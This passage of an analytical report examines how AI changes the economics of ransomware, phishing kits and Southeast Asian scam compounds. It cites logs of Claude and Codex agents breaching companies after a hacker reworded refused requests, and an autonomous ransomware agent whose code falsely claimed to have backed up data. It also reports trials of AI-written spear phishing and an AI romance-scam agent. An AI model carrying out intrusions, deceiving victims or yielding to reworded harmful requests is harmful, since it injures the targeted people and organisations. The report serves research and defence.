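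In 2025 the ransomware group Akira benefited from a flaw in SonicWall devices, which many companies use for remote access. It kept using passwords stolen through the flaw even after customers had installed the fix. Akira received 78 payments worth more than $42 million in the first half of 2025, compared with 39 payments worth $8.7 million in the first half of 2026, when it had no similar campaign. GuidePoint concludes that access to victims' networks determines ransomware payments in the short term.

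The two findings fit together if access varies a lot in quality. A $439 login to a small company can't replace a flaw that opens hundreds of networks, and most of the glut that Darkweb IQ describes is access that is hard to use. Lyne and MacColl seem right about ordinary access but seem to dismiss the scarce kind too quickly. AI that reliably found flaws in common devices could give other groups a year like Akira's, at least until they had more victims than they could handle.

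*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes FortiBleed, an AI-driven password-theft campaign that researchers have linked to the INC and Lynx ransomware groups. Uren thinks the groups are using AI to hack more often because each hack is less likely to bring in money. New flaws had not yet become a more common way for attackers to get in by early 2026, when a Sophos survey found that the share of victims who blamed an exploited flaw had fallen from 32 to 18 per cent in a year.

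### Hackers who let AI do the work

If technical skill were the main limit on income, a beginner with a good agent should be able to earn a living from extortion. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hacker who tried. He had installed his agents on a server he had broken into. When the server's owner found them, the researchers obtained the records of more than 1,000 sessions and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

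The hacker was apparently a young man in Addis Ababa. The researchers identified him partly because he had asked Claude to edit his CV. He often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. His own work was taking over other people's Claude installations, directing the agent and rewording the few requests that the models refused.

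He also had Claude write a report, titled "Goldmine", ranking the companies by how much ransom their data might bring, which is the use of AI that Lyne and MacColl consider most promising. He eventually obtained a list of ways to make money, including extortion and selling access, but the logs contain no sign that he earned anything. He may have done so elsewhere, but Uren reports that another lone hacker, who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies, also struggled to turn access into cash. Even when they knew what data was worth, both men still needed a buyer or a reputation that would persuade victims to pay.

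Open-weight models are unlikely to make it easier for hackers to get paid. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the hacker in Addis Ababa could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6 running on his own computer. This would hide his activity from a model provider, but he would still have to find someone to pay him.

JadePuffer went further and demanded a ransom. In *JADEPUFFER*, a report for the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of ransomware in which an AI agent ran the whole operation. The agent entered one server, searched it for passwords, and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent found and corrected its own mistake in 31 seconds.

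The attack was badly executed as extortion. The agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. The address belongs to a real wallet, but Clark could not determine whether the attacker controlled it. The agent also wrote in its code that it had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

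People did more in this attack than the label "agentic" suggests. Lyne and MacColl write that a human directed the choice of target, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. Clark does not know where the agent got the password for the database server, so the operator may have supplied it. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says the operator seems unskilled, because anyone with experience would have made sure to keep the key. A more careful operator could easily fix these mistakes. JadePuffer is therefore better evidence about its operator than about how far AI can automate extortion.

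Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a laboratory prototype, described in *Ransomware 3.0*, that uses a language model to survey a computer, pick out sensitive files, write code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and compose a personalized ransom note. They tested it with two open-weight models and estimated that a full run of these steps would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5, or almost nothing with a small open-weight model. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its code worked at all. In rare cases, such errors could make files unrecoverable.

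The $0.70 covers only part of an attack, because the prototype starts on a machine that the attacker has already infected, does not spread to others, and stops before negotiation and payment. In Galinkin's model, it would replace at most the $3,000 spent on ransomware, leaving $1,200 for access and the loader. At a payment rate of 28 per cent, the break-even ransom would fall from $15,000 to about $4,300. The break-even ransom would hardly change for a criminal who would otherwise have bought ransomware at the median price of $10.50.

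Raz and colleagues expect the larger change to come from saving labour, since automation could make it worthwhile to attack small victims that gangs now ignore. This is the best argument for taking cheap attacks seriously. An attacker who needs $15,000 from each victim has no reason to target a business that would never pay more than $5,000, but one who needs only $4,300 does. Attackers would still need people or software to collect the many small payments.

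More capable attackers are also handing work to AI agents. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. The attackers ranged from state agencies to individuals. Anthropic selected these cases from misuse it had found, so they provide little evidence of how common such attacks are.

### Making stolen data pay

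The best test of Lyne and MacColl's argument is FulcrumSec, a group that appeared in autumn 2025. It steals data without encrypting anything, and usually gets in with exposed passwords or through badly configured storage. It uses AI on the data it steals but, according to Uren, does not need AI to hack.

In one negotiation that GuidePoint Security followed, FulcrumSec explained to a victim step by step how its databases linked a single customer's record to bank details, identity documents and a loan history. GuidePoint inferred that the group had used a model, though it did not see the model at work, because people without inside knowledge could hardly have untangled the databases in the time available. Most gangs set their demands by looking up a company's revenue, but FulcrumSec could justify its price by pointing to the data itself, and had little reason to lower it.

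In June 2026 FulcrumSec told the website DataBreaches.net that it had taken 1.3 terabytes of data from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and had first asked for $25 million. The group said that AI agents had analysed some of the company's private research models and that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years of work. It also sends journalists polished, AI-written reports on its breaches to increase pressure on victims. People apparently still break in, set the price and decide whom to contact, while AI reads the data and writes much of the correspondence.

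Uren says that FulcrumSec sometimes gets paid. But neither Uren nor GuidePoint gives the group's income or compares its payment rate with that of similar groups, so outsiders can't tell how much the analysis adds. Even a small effect would matter, because by the earlier calculation, raising the payment rate by little more than one percentage point would be worth as much as halving the cost of an attack. If the method works, Lyne and MacColl expect specialists to start selling it to other groups as a service.

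AI could also help criminals make money from victims who refuse to pay. Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that opened in March 2026, sells data stolen in ransomware attacks. Ransomware groups have plenty of data they could sell there. When British police broke into LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the group had kept stolen data even after victims had paid. Timothy notes in *Beware the Ransomware Rescuer* that criminals sometimes keep several copies to sell later or to extort victims again. Sorting all this data by hand would take far too long, but a language model could pick out the documents that someone might buy.

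Resale changes the break-even calculation. Let r be what a group earns on average from the data of a victim who does not pay. Expected profit becomes px + (1 − p)r − c, and the break-even ransom becomes:

x = (c − (1 − p)r) ÷ p

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker earns $5,000 (r) from each victim who does not pay the ransom. If an attack costs $4,200 and 28 per cent of victims pay, this income lowers the break-even ransom from $15,000 to about $2,100. Halving the cost of an attack instead would lower it only to $7,500.

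Lyne and MacColl do not yet know whether Leak Bazaar will last, and they find little evidence that criminals are widely using AI to sort or resell stolen data. Finding buyers may be harder than finding documents worth selling. If every group with stolen files began selling the best of them, the price could fall, as the price of access did.

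## Phishing kits: how an expert technique becomes a subscription

Initial access brokers sell, among other things, stolen logins, which phishing kits collect in bulk. Kits are also a good case for studying commoditisation, because researchers can date when sellers adopted a difficult technique, and court cases have revealed what some sellers earned from it.

### What criminals can buy ready-made

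*Plug and Prey?* treats a commodity as something a buyer can get equally well from several sellers. It draws on transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses make what they need and when they buy it. Strangers can trade standard goods on an open market. But when a good is tailored to one customer, or one side could easily cheat the other, the trade requires more trust, so criminals tend to make the good themselves or buy it in invitation-only circles.

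The researchers studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017 to find out which parts of cybercrime had become commodities. They trained a program to sort 44,000 listings by type and used buyers' feedback as a minimum count of sales. They found sellers in all ten of the program's categories of criminal supplies, but cash-out listings, which include stolen card details as well as money laundering, brought in 93 per cent of the roughly $8.5 million that buyers spent. Websites, the category closest to phishing kits, brought in $286,405, and hosting only $1,182. In a sample of 1,500 listings checked by hand, nobody offered customer support or webinjects, the add-on code that programs like Zeus used to attack a particular bank's site.

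These figures probably understate the trade in kits. The researchers note that subscriptions may sell better elsewhere, and phishing services mostly sell theirs through private Telegram channels.

The six-stage account of how a cybercrime grows, which Hughes and colleagues take from Anderson and colleagues, adds a sense of time. For kits that defeat two-factor login, the stages look roughly like this:

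| Stage | Kits that defeat two-factor login |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Companies add a second factor, so a password alone is worth less |
| Barriers to entry | Attackers need servers that relay a login as it happens |
| Pathways to scale | Sellers rent out a finished service |
| Bottlenecks | Customers have to turn stolen accounts into money |
| Weak defence | Many companies keep second factors that victims can be tricked into using |
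| Saturation | More customers pursue the same mailboxes |

### From free software to a monthly fee

A second factor is an extra proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone. An ordinary phishing page collects the password, but the attacker can do little with it if the real site also requires a code. Session interception overcomes this by placing the fake site between the victim and the real one. The victim completes a genuine login through the fake site, and the attacker keeps the session token, a digital pass that the real site issues so that users don't have to log in again on every page.

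Security testers had free software for intercepting sessions by 2017, but its users had to set it up and run the servers themselves. The Tycoon phishing kit appeared in 2023 without this technique. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) explains that its developer added session interception as second factors made plain phishing harder. The new version, Tycoon 2FA, was on sale by August 2023, about six years after the free software became available. Less than two years later, in spring 2025, it accounted for 89 per cent of the rented phishing activity seen by the email security company Barracuda, according to its *Threat Spotlight* (2026).

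The seller of Tycoon 2FA did not need to invent the technique behind it. Trend Micro linked the kit to someone who had defaced websites, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes it as a specialised evolution of earlier phishing frameworks.

A newer technique seems to have become available to rent faster. In device-code phishing, the attacker persuades the victim to approve a login on Microsoft's real website, using a feature meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. Microsoft described a campaign of this kind in February 2025. In March 2026, 13 months later, the security company Sekoia published an analysis of EvilTokens, a service that rents out the technique. By July, *AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service* (Pieterse, 2026) had documented two more kits. These dates show when defenders reported the activity, and criminals may have started earlier.

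AI may have helped the developers build the two new kits, since Pieterse found long explanatory comments and other signs of AI-written code in both. But one kit was openly built on existing security-testing software, and both used only techniques that researchers had already published. The developers saved time by copying as well as by using AI, and the finished kits don't show how much each contributed.

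### What sellers charge and what they leave out

Tycoon 2FA cost from $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, according to Microsoft. Its main competitor, RaccoonO365, charged $355 for 30 days and $999 for 90, according to Cloudflare. One would expect prices this similar for a commodity.

For this money, a Tycoon 2FA customer got page templates, hosting and a control panel that listed the victims and their stolen logins. The service did not send the emails. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) explains that customers used other suppliers for mass mailing, and often rented cheap virtual computers from a service called RedVDS. The main developer, whom Microsoft believes to be in Pakistan, had partners for marketing, payments and technical support.

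RaccoonO365 shows how little such a business can earn. Microsoft traced at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency to it over a little more than a year, and estimated that this came from 100 to 200 subscriptions, which is probably an undercount. The Hacker News (2025) mentions a leader and four co-conspirators. An equal split of the traced income would give each of the five $20,000 before costs, and the whole sum is less than mango's team at Conti cost in a month. A firm of this size can maintain and copy software, but it can't pay for much research.

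Customers used the kits to steal at least 5,000 Microsoft logins, paying roughly $20 in fees for each. The totals for fees and logins are both minimums, so the true fee per login could be higher or lower. A subscriber who entered the maximum of 9,000 email addresses a day for 30 days would pay about an eighth of a cent per address, so a cheaper kit would hardly change the economics of an attack.

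Lighthouse, a kit for phishing by text message, operated on a much larger scale. Google sued its alleged operators in November 2025. In the complaint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Files Lawsuit to Dismantle 'Lighthouse' Smishing Kit*, Google called the kit "phishing for dummies" and counted more than 600 website templates imitating over 400 organisations. The Hacker News' *Google Sues China-Based Hackers Behind $1 Billion Lighthouse Phishing Platform* (2025) reports over a million victims in 120 countries and more than $1 billion in proceeds. Subscription fees could hardly total that much, so the figure presumably counts what customers stole. If so, phishing money goes overwhelmingly to the people who use the kits and those who help them cash out.

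### Where AI entered the kits

Phishing kits were highly automated before they included generative AI. In early 2025, the developers of Darcula, another text-message phishing service, released a program that copied any company's website when a customer entered its address. Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy* explains that criminals could now imitate small and regional brands, which they had mostly ignored because the return was too low. On 23 April 2025, the developers added generative AI, which creates forms to collect victims' details and translates the forms into other languages. Since the program already copied the page, AI saved customers only the remaining coding and translation.

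Other sellers followed. By September 2025 RaccoonO365 was advertising AI-MailCheck, a tool that Microsoft says was designed to make attacks larger and more effective. The operators of Tycoon 2FA used AI to produce harmless-looking decoy pages for visitors they did not want to attack, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*.

AI also began to write the messages. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of device-code attacks, and inferred that the attackers used AI to personalise them. The inference is not certain, because software can vary a template without AI. But Talos, the research arm of the technology company Cisco, notes that Microsoft also found AI-personalised messages in the EvilTokens campaign.

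The most consequential addition to phishing kits is a language model that reads the stolen mailbox after the login. Pieterse found this feature in a kit he nicknamed TokenLover. The model picks out invoices, contracts and unpaid balances and works out who approves payments, which is the information a fraudster needs to divert a payment. It can run on an outside company's servers or on the criminal's own machine, which in practice means using an open-weight model. The other kit Pieterse found, YaksaLover, has no AI features, although its developer apparently wrote it with AI.

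There is little sign that sellers charged extra for these AI features. Darcula's developers presented their AI as an update for existing customers, and Netcraft mentions no surcharge. RaccoonO365 promoted AI-MailCheck as a new service, so it may have cost more, but Microsoft gives no price. TokenLover has several subscription levels and lets the seller switch features on or off for each user, which would make a surcharge easy. Customers can also use their own key for an AI service, in which case they would pay the AI provider directly.

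Competition would explain low or absent surcharges. A seller can charge extra for a feature only until rivals offer it too, and any rival can connect a kit to a model that somebody else has trained. Customers then get the benefit. Many of them would not have used AI otherwise, since Hughes and colleagues find that low-skilled offenders get little from AI coding tools and prefer ready-made scripts. These customers get AI as part of a kit they already rent, whereas other criminals sell chatbots as separate products.

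### A trial of AI-written phishing

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace the expert who researches a target and writes a personal message. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and emails at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants knew they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record their clicks.

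The researchers built a tool, based mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that searched the web for each participant and wrote an email to suit. It produced an accurate profile in 88 per cent of cases. They compared four kinds of email:

| Email | Participants who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12 per cent |
| Written by human experts | 54 per cent |
| Researched and written by AI | 54 per cent |
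| AI with human help | 56 per cent |

The gap between 12 and 54 per cent is too large to be chance, but the finding that AI matched the experts is much less certain. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and a result of 54 per cent in a group that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The trial also compared generic emails with personalised ones, so it mostly measured the value of personalisation. AI contributed by doing the personal research without an expert.

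Real targets would probably click less often. The participants had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the tool find the right person, and they were expecting emails from a study they had joined. They also only had to click, while a phisher needs the victim to complete a login as well. But both models date from 2024, and a criminal today could use far better ones.

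Defenders can use the same models. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 381 emails, it detected 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. If a filter removes a phishing email before anyone reads it, the attacker earns nothing from it, even if half its readers would have clicked.

### Why more clicks need not bring more money

Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. An increase that large can result from a very small initial profit. For example, if a personal email earns $1.02 on average and costs $1.00 to research and write by hand, the profit is two cents. If AI cuts the cost to two cents, the profit rises to a dollar, 50 times as much, even though the email still earns $1.02. The initial profit may well be small, since Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt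 and colleagues in which phishing was so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up.

Real campaigns also succeed with a far smaller share of their messages than the trial did. Microsoft blocked more than 30 million Tycoon 2FA emails in a single month of 2025, and estimates that the service has had about 96,000 victims in total.

Even a successful theft is only the start. A criminal's income depends on how many logins he steals and how many he has time to exploit:

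income = v × the smaller of (n × c × s) and K

Here n is the number of messages that reach an inbox, c is the click rate, s is the share of clickers who then give up a usable login, K is the number of accounts the criminal can exploit in the period, and v is what he makes from each.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, half of those who click give up a login, and the criminal can exploit 20 accounts a month at $500 each. With a click rate of 6 per cent, he steals 30 logins, uses 20 and makes $10,000. If AI doubles the click rate to 12 per cent, he steals 60 logins but still makes $10,000. He could sell the other 40, but the glut of cheap access would keep the price down. A beginner with a click rate of 1 per cent steals only five logins, so doubling his click rate doubles his income from $2,500 to $5,000.

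TokenLover's mailbox analysis could raise K. If it let the first criminal exploit 40 accounts instead of 20, he would make $15,000 at the old click rate and $20,000 at the new one. Pieterse reports that one operator can now manage dozens of victims from a single screen, work that used to take a skilled attacker's full attention. Developers have good reason to add such a feature if their customers already have more stolen mailboxes than they can read.

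AI does less for the steps after that. Criminals still need a bank account they control to receive a diverted payment. The text-message fraudsters have to load stolen cards onto phones, and Krebs on Security (2025) explains that they then usually wait seven to ten days before using or selling them. Banks and security software stop some frauds even after a successful theft, and Microsoft acknowledges that not every stolen login leads to fraud. If these later steps limit how much criminals make, neither writing better emails nor reading mailboxes faster will bring in more money.

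### What takedowns did to supply

In September 2025 Microsoft and Cloudflare disrupted RaccoonO365, and Microsoft seized 338 of its websites. The sellers told customers to move to a new plan and offered an extra week's subscription as compensation, as a software company might after an outage.

Microsoft thinks Tycoon 2FA probably became popular because rivals were disrupted, including RaccoonO365 and an older service called Caffeine. The dates don't support this for RaccoonO365. Tycoon 2FA already accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing that Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, before the RaccoonO365 seizure. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, saw Tycoon 2FA attacks fall from 11,199 in July 2025 to 5,982 in August, and they kept falling after the disruption of RaccoonO365 began.

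On 4 March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and their partners moved against Tycoon 2FA itself, seizing 330 web domains. Security companies measured the effect in different ways:

| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Daily Tycoon 2FA activity against its customers | Normal level | 25 per cent of normal on 4 and 5 March, then back to normal |
| Okta | Tycoon 2FA attempts against Microsoft users who log in through Okta | 885 in the preceding month | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |
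| SecurityWeek, using Barracuda's data | Attacks with Tycoon 2FA and three rival kits | About 20 million | Over 23 million |

Tycoon 2FA recovered within days, and CrowdStrike had seen no reports of arrests. Some of the service's domains and servers had survived the operation, and its operators soon acquired more. But it lost its leading position. Barracuda found that customers had moved to Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy and Sneaky 2FA, and that these kits had improved their features, often with tools that Tycoon 2FA had used. Individual customers also kept running modified copies of its code, which police could not stop by seizing the seller's websites. The police action displaced more phishing capacity than it destroyed, as had happened with ransomware affiliates.

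Some users apparently changed technique as well. Okta and Barracuda found device-code campaigns that resembled earlier Tycoon 2FA attacks. Huntress counted 1,380 per cent more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. The takedown can't be the only cause, since half of those four months came before it. New techniques also show large percentage increases because they start from very little.

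Repeated takedowns still disrupt the trade. RedVDS lost more than 95 per cent of its infrastructure after Microsoft acted against it in January 2026, and other operations led to arrests in Egypt and Nigeria. According to Microsoft, many sellers have closed down or retreated into private channels. Transaction cost economics would predict this when trading with strangers becomes dangerous. Tycoon 2FA's operator refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators unless someone he trusted introduced them, and a rule like that also shuts out beginners who know nobody in the trade.

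## Scam compounds: when AI replaces or assists workers

Phishing can succeed with one convincing message, but fraud in scam compounds takes weeks of conversation, and most workers there spend their days typing. A language model could in principle do that job. Whether the owners would want to replace a worker with one depends on how much the worker costs them and how much money the worker brings in.

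### How a compound makes money

One of the most damaging frauds run from scam compounds is romance-baiting, in which a scammer wins a stranger's affection and then persuades them to invest in a fake scheme. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficked, and 30 were more senior, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

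The researchers divide the fraud into three stages. In the "Hook", workers send messages that seem meant for someone else, or approach people through dating profiles, and find out how much money each person has and how lonely they are. In the "Line", a worker poses as a wealthy friend or lover for weeks or months. In the "Sinker", a senior specialist takes over, leads the victim to a fake trading platform, lets them withdraw small winnings and then presses for larger deposits. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages, and the rest handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology.

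Most of the conversation follows a script. A Malaysian survivor said that he and his colleagues copied and pasted prepared dialogues, although they were also trained to give the target "emotional value". Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask much about that work. The other materials are cheap. Identities for setting up profiles cost $70 to $100, and a Chinese survivor had heard that a copy of a trading platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao.

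Supervisors enforce output with violence. The 19 survivors whom the UN human rights office interviewed for *A Wicked Problem* (2026) described working days of 16 to 19 hours, confiscated passports, and morning assemblies at which managers tortured members of low-performing teams in front of the rest. One Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 for the company. Workers who missed their targets ran up "debts", and managers could sell them to another compound. Most of the survivors received some wages, but none received the full amount promised. But according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one man in a compound in Laos did get his promised $1,200 salary, as did others who worked alongside him.

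### How much money and how many workers

Every figure for the size of this industry is an estimate. Internazionale's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports one that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published in July 2026. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) gives another, which Chainalysis supplied to a US Senate committee.

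| What the estimate covers | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion | UNODC, in Internazionale |
| Yearly value of the scam industry in the Mekong region | Over $43.8 billion | Outside estimate cited by OHCHR |
| Cryptocurrency taken by scams worldwide, 2025 | At least $14 billion, likely to pass $17 billion | Burns Koven |
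| People working in South-East Asian scam operations | At least 300,000 | Outside estimate cited by OHCHR |

UNODC counts what victims lost, and some of that money presumably went to scammers outside compounds. Chainalysis counts only cryptocurrency it can connect to a scam, so it misses bank transfers. The Mekong estimate is closest to what compounds earn. Dividing it by 300,000 workers gives about $146,000 per worker per year, or $12,000 a month. This figure is very rough because the two estimates cover different areas and the workforce may be larger. But the Bangladeshi man's contract works out at $133,000 a year, so the managers who wrote it seem to have expected a similar amount.

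### Guarantee marketplaces

Compounds buy many of their supplies through guarantee marketplaces, which operate largely on the messaging service Telegram. These marketplaces advertise vendors and hold the buyer's money until the vendor delivers, so criminals who don't know each other can trade. According to Burns Koven, two Chinese-language marketplaces, Huione and Xinbi, have dominated the trade in recent years. Their vendors sell lists of potential victims, social media accounts, web hosting, passports, face-altering software and money laundering. OHCHR reports that traffickers have also sold workers through online marketplaces.

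In 2025 FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau, cut the Huione Group off from the American financial system, and Telegram removed some accounts belonging to Huione's marketplace. The marketplace effectively shut down, but Burns Koven found that its vendors carried on with little interruption. Most of them already advertised on several platforms, and customers could find their ratings and reviews elsewhere.

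Launderers are probably the most important vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) gives Chainalysis' estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 through nearly 1,800 active wallets. A few years earlier they had used a handful. Part of this money came from scams, but the networks also serve other criminals.

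### Where the profits go

A scam compound needs land, buildings, guards and the goodwill of whoever controls the area, whereas a ransomware group can operate from rented servers and its members' homes. UNODC concluded in April 2025 that the groups behind the compounds had reached industrial scale by reinvesting their profits and using large multilingual workforces, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

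The buildings are the most visible investment. The O'Smach Resort, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, covers about 197 acres and held 10,000 workers, according to *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026), which is based on a tour with the Thai military. Survivors told OHCHR about compounds of more than 500 acres with supermarkets, restaurants, salons and casinos. Operators recover some of this spending by overcharging the people they have locked in, sometimes $50 for a single painkiller.

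Compounds also have to keep the power and internet on. In early 2025, Thailand began disrupting electricity, internet and fuel supplies to compounds across its borders. Dozens of Starlink satellite internet receivers have since turned up in compounds around Myawaddy, Myanmar. Smugglers hide satellite equipment for scam operations in ordinary sea freight, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*.

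Nobody has a good estimate of what compounds spend on protection, though the evidence that they pay for it is strong. Survivors saw police officers collect payments from managers, who also seemed to know about raids in advance. UN News (2026) reports that police in the Philippines found a logbook that listed politicians, municipal officials and police officers among the guests a compound had entertained. The United States has imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, an armed group in Myanmar, and on nine people who operated in the town of Shwe Kokko under its protection. The only percentage is for a much smaller business, scams run by inmates in Colombian prisons. *Scam centres* (2026), a brief by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), says that guards there take half of what the inmates make. It also warns that a crackdown may be an attempt to negotiate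 for a share of the profits.

In the reinvestment model described earlier, bribes reduce the share of capacity that a group loses each period, but they do not make a compound bigger. New sites abroad do both to some extent, adding capacity and reducing losses. In Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, UNODC's Benedikt Hofmann describes the industry's spread to other regions as partly natural growth and partly a hedge against further disruption in South-East Asia.

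Some of the profit leaves the business. In October 2025 the United States indicted Chen Zhi, a businessman linked to Cambodia's Prince Holding Group, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth $14 billion. This is about a third of the Mekong industry's estimated yearly income, although some of the value may come from a rise in the price of Bitcoin. If the allegations are correct, this network had far more money than it could use to expand, so a lack of funds did not limit its growth.

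### Advertised tools and tools in use

Vendors advertise AI for almost every part of a scam. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks, describes borderline-legal companies that use Telegram to sell deepfakes, machine translation, mass messaging and software for monitoring workers' screens. Advertisements show only that vendors hope to sell these products. Payment records and testimony from people who worked in compounds are better evidence that anyone uses them.

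From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam-compound insiders about AI, and all 34 said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides the user's location. They pasted in a victim's messages and copied the reply it generated, translated their own messages into languages such as Arabic or Italian, or asked for a rewrite in the style of an upper-class professional. The result suggests that the practice is common, but it does not prove that every compound uses ChatGPT, because charities and survivor networks referred many of the interviewees and several may have come from the same compounds.

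Fewer than 35 per cent described anything closer to automation, such as AI-written opening messages or one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a compound that had fully automated the Line stage with AI.

Insiders also had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, because their managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes sense for a hosted model, but a Chinese open-weight model running on the compound's own computers would not need to send anything to China. The managers either did not know this or did not trust it.

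Haotian AI, the best-known product for video calls, replaces the user's face with someone else's as they speak. It works with WhatsApp, WeChat and Telegram and has about 50 settings for details such as cheekbone size, according to *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams*. The tracing company Elliptic found that four wallets linked to Haotian had received at least $3.9 million, almost half of it tied to a scam marketplace under US sanctions. A reporter for 404 Media's *'HELLO BOSS'* tested a copy on a gaming laptop and saw his own face, including his stubble, on another person during a Microsoft Teams call.

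Haotian still needs a person in front of the camera. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) explains that compounds employ people known as "AI models" to take the video calls while the software swaps their faces. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, which quotes the 404 Media investigation, says that the product is likely based on open-source face-swapping tools and that customers are really paying for technical support. This business is much like that of the people who configured Zeus for a monthly fee.

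Voice alteration is harder to assess. GI-TOC lists cloned voices among the tools scammers use to impersonate relatives and colleagues, and vendors on the guarantee marketplaces sell them. But romance-baiting takes place mostly in text, and the practices insiders described to Gressel and colleagues were brief video calls with a swapped face.

In her testimony, Burns Koven reported that scams with visible cryptocurrency links to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams, and received nine times as many transfers per day. She reads this as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once. But large operations are also more likely to buy such software, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. She also rates scams that bought social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams.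 Bulk accounts can hardly have caused such a large difference, so most of it must reflect the kind of scammer who buys them.

Scam compounds seem to spend very little of their income on AI. All the money traced to Haotian over several years is less than 0.01 per cent of the Mekong scam industry's estimated annual income.

### A week of conversation with a person and a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the Line stage alone. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o. The volunteers believed both were human.

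The agent needed a good deal of engineering to pass as a person. It waited before replying, broke long messages into short bursts, added typing errors and went offline at night. It kept a summary of each day's chat for later reference, and a separate check determined whether to revive a conversation that had gone quiet.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading platform. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers and the human partners 18 per cent. Volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". They also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

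The result for trust is firmer than the result for obedience. Only 22 people completed the study, so the percentages represent about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Under the usual exact test for paired results, that gap is statistically significant only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one of them.

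The human partners were also not real scammers. They didn't have months of practice or a supervisor threatening to beat them, and Gressel and colleagues accept that a syndicate's own workers would probably do better. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking for a week, but many real targets stop replying early. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending away one's savings. Both models are now old, though, and a current one would probably hold a more convincing conversation.

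When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, since almost everyone who had become suspicious during the week had accepted the agent's excuses. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers had evidently noticed differences they could use once they knew to look for them. A warning at the right time might therefore protect some victims.

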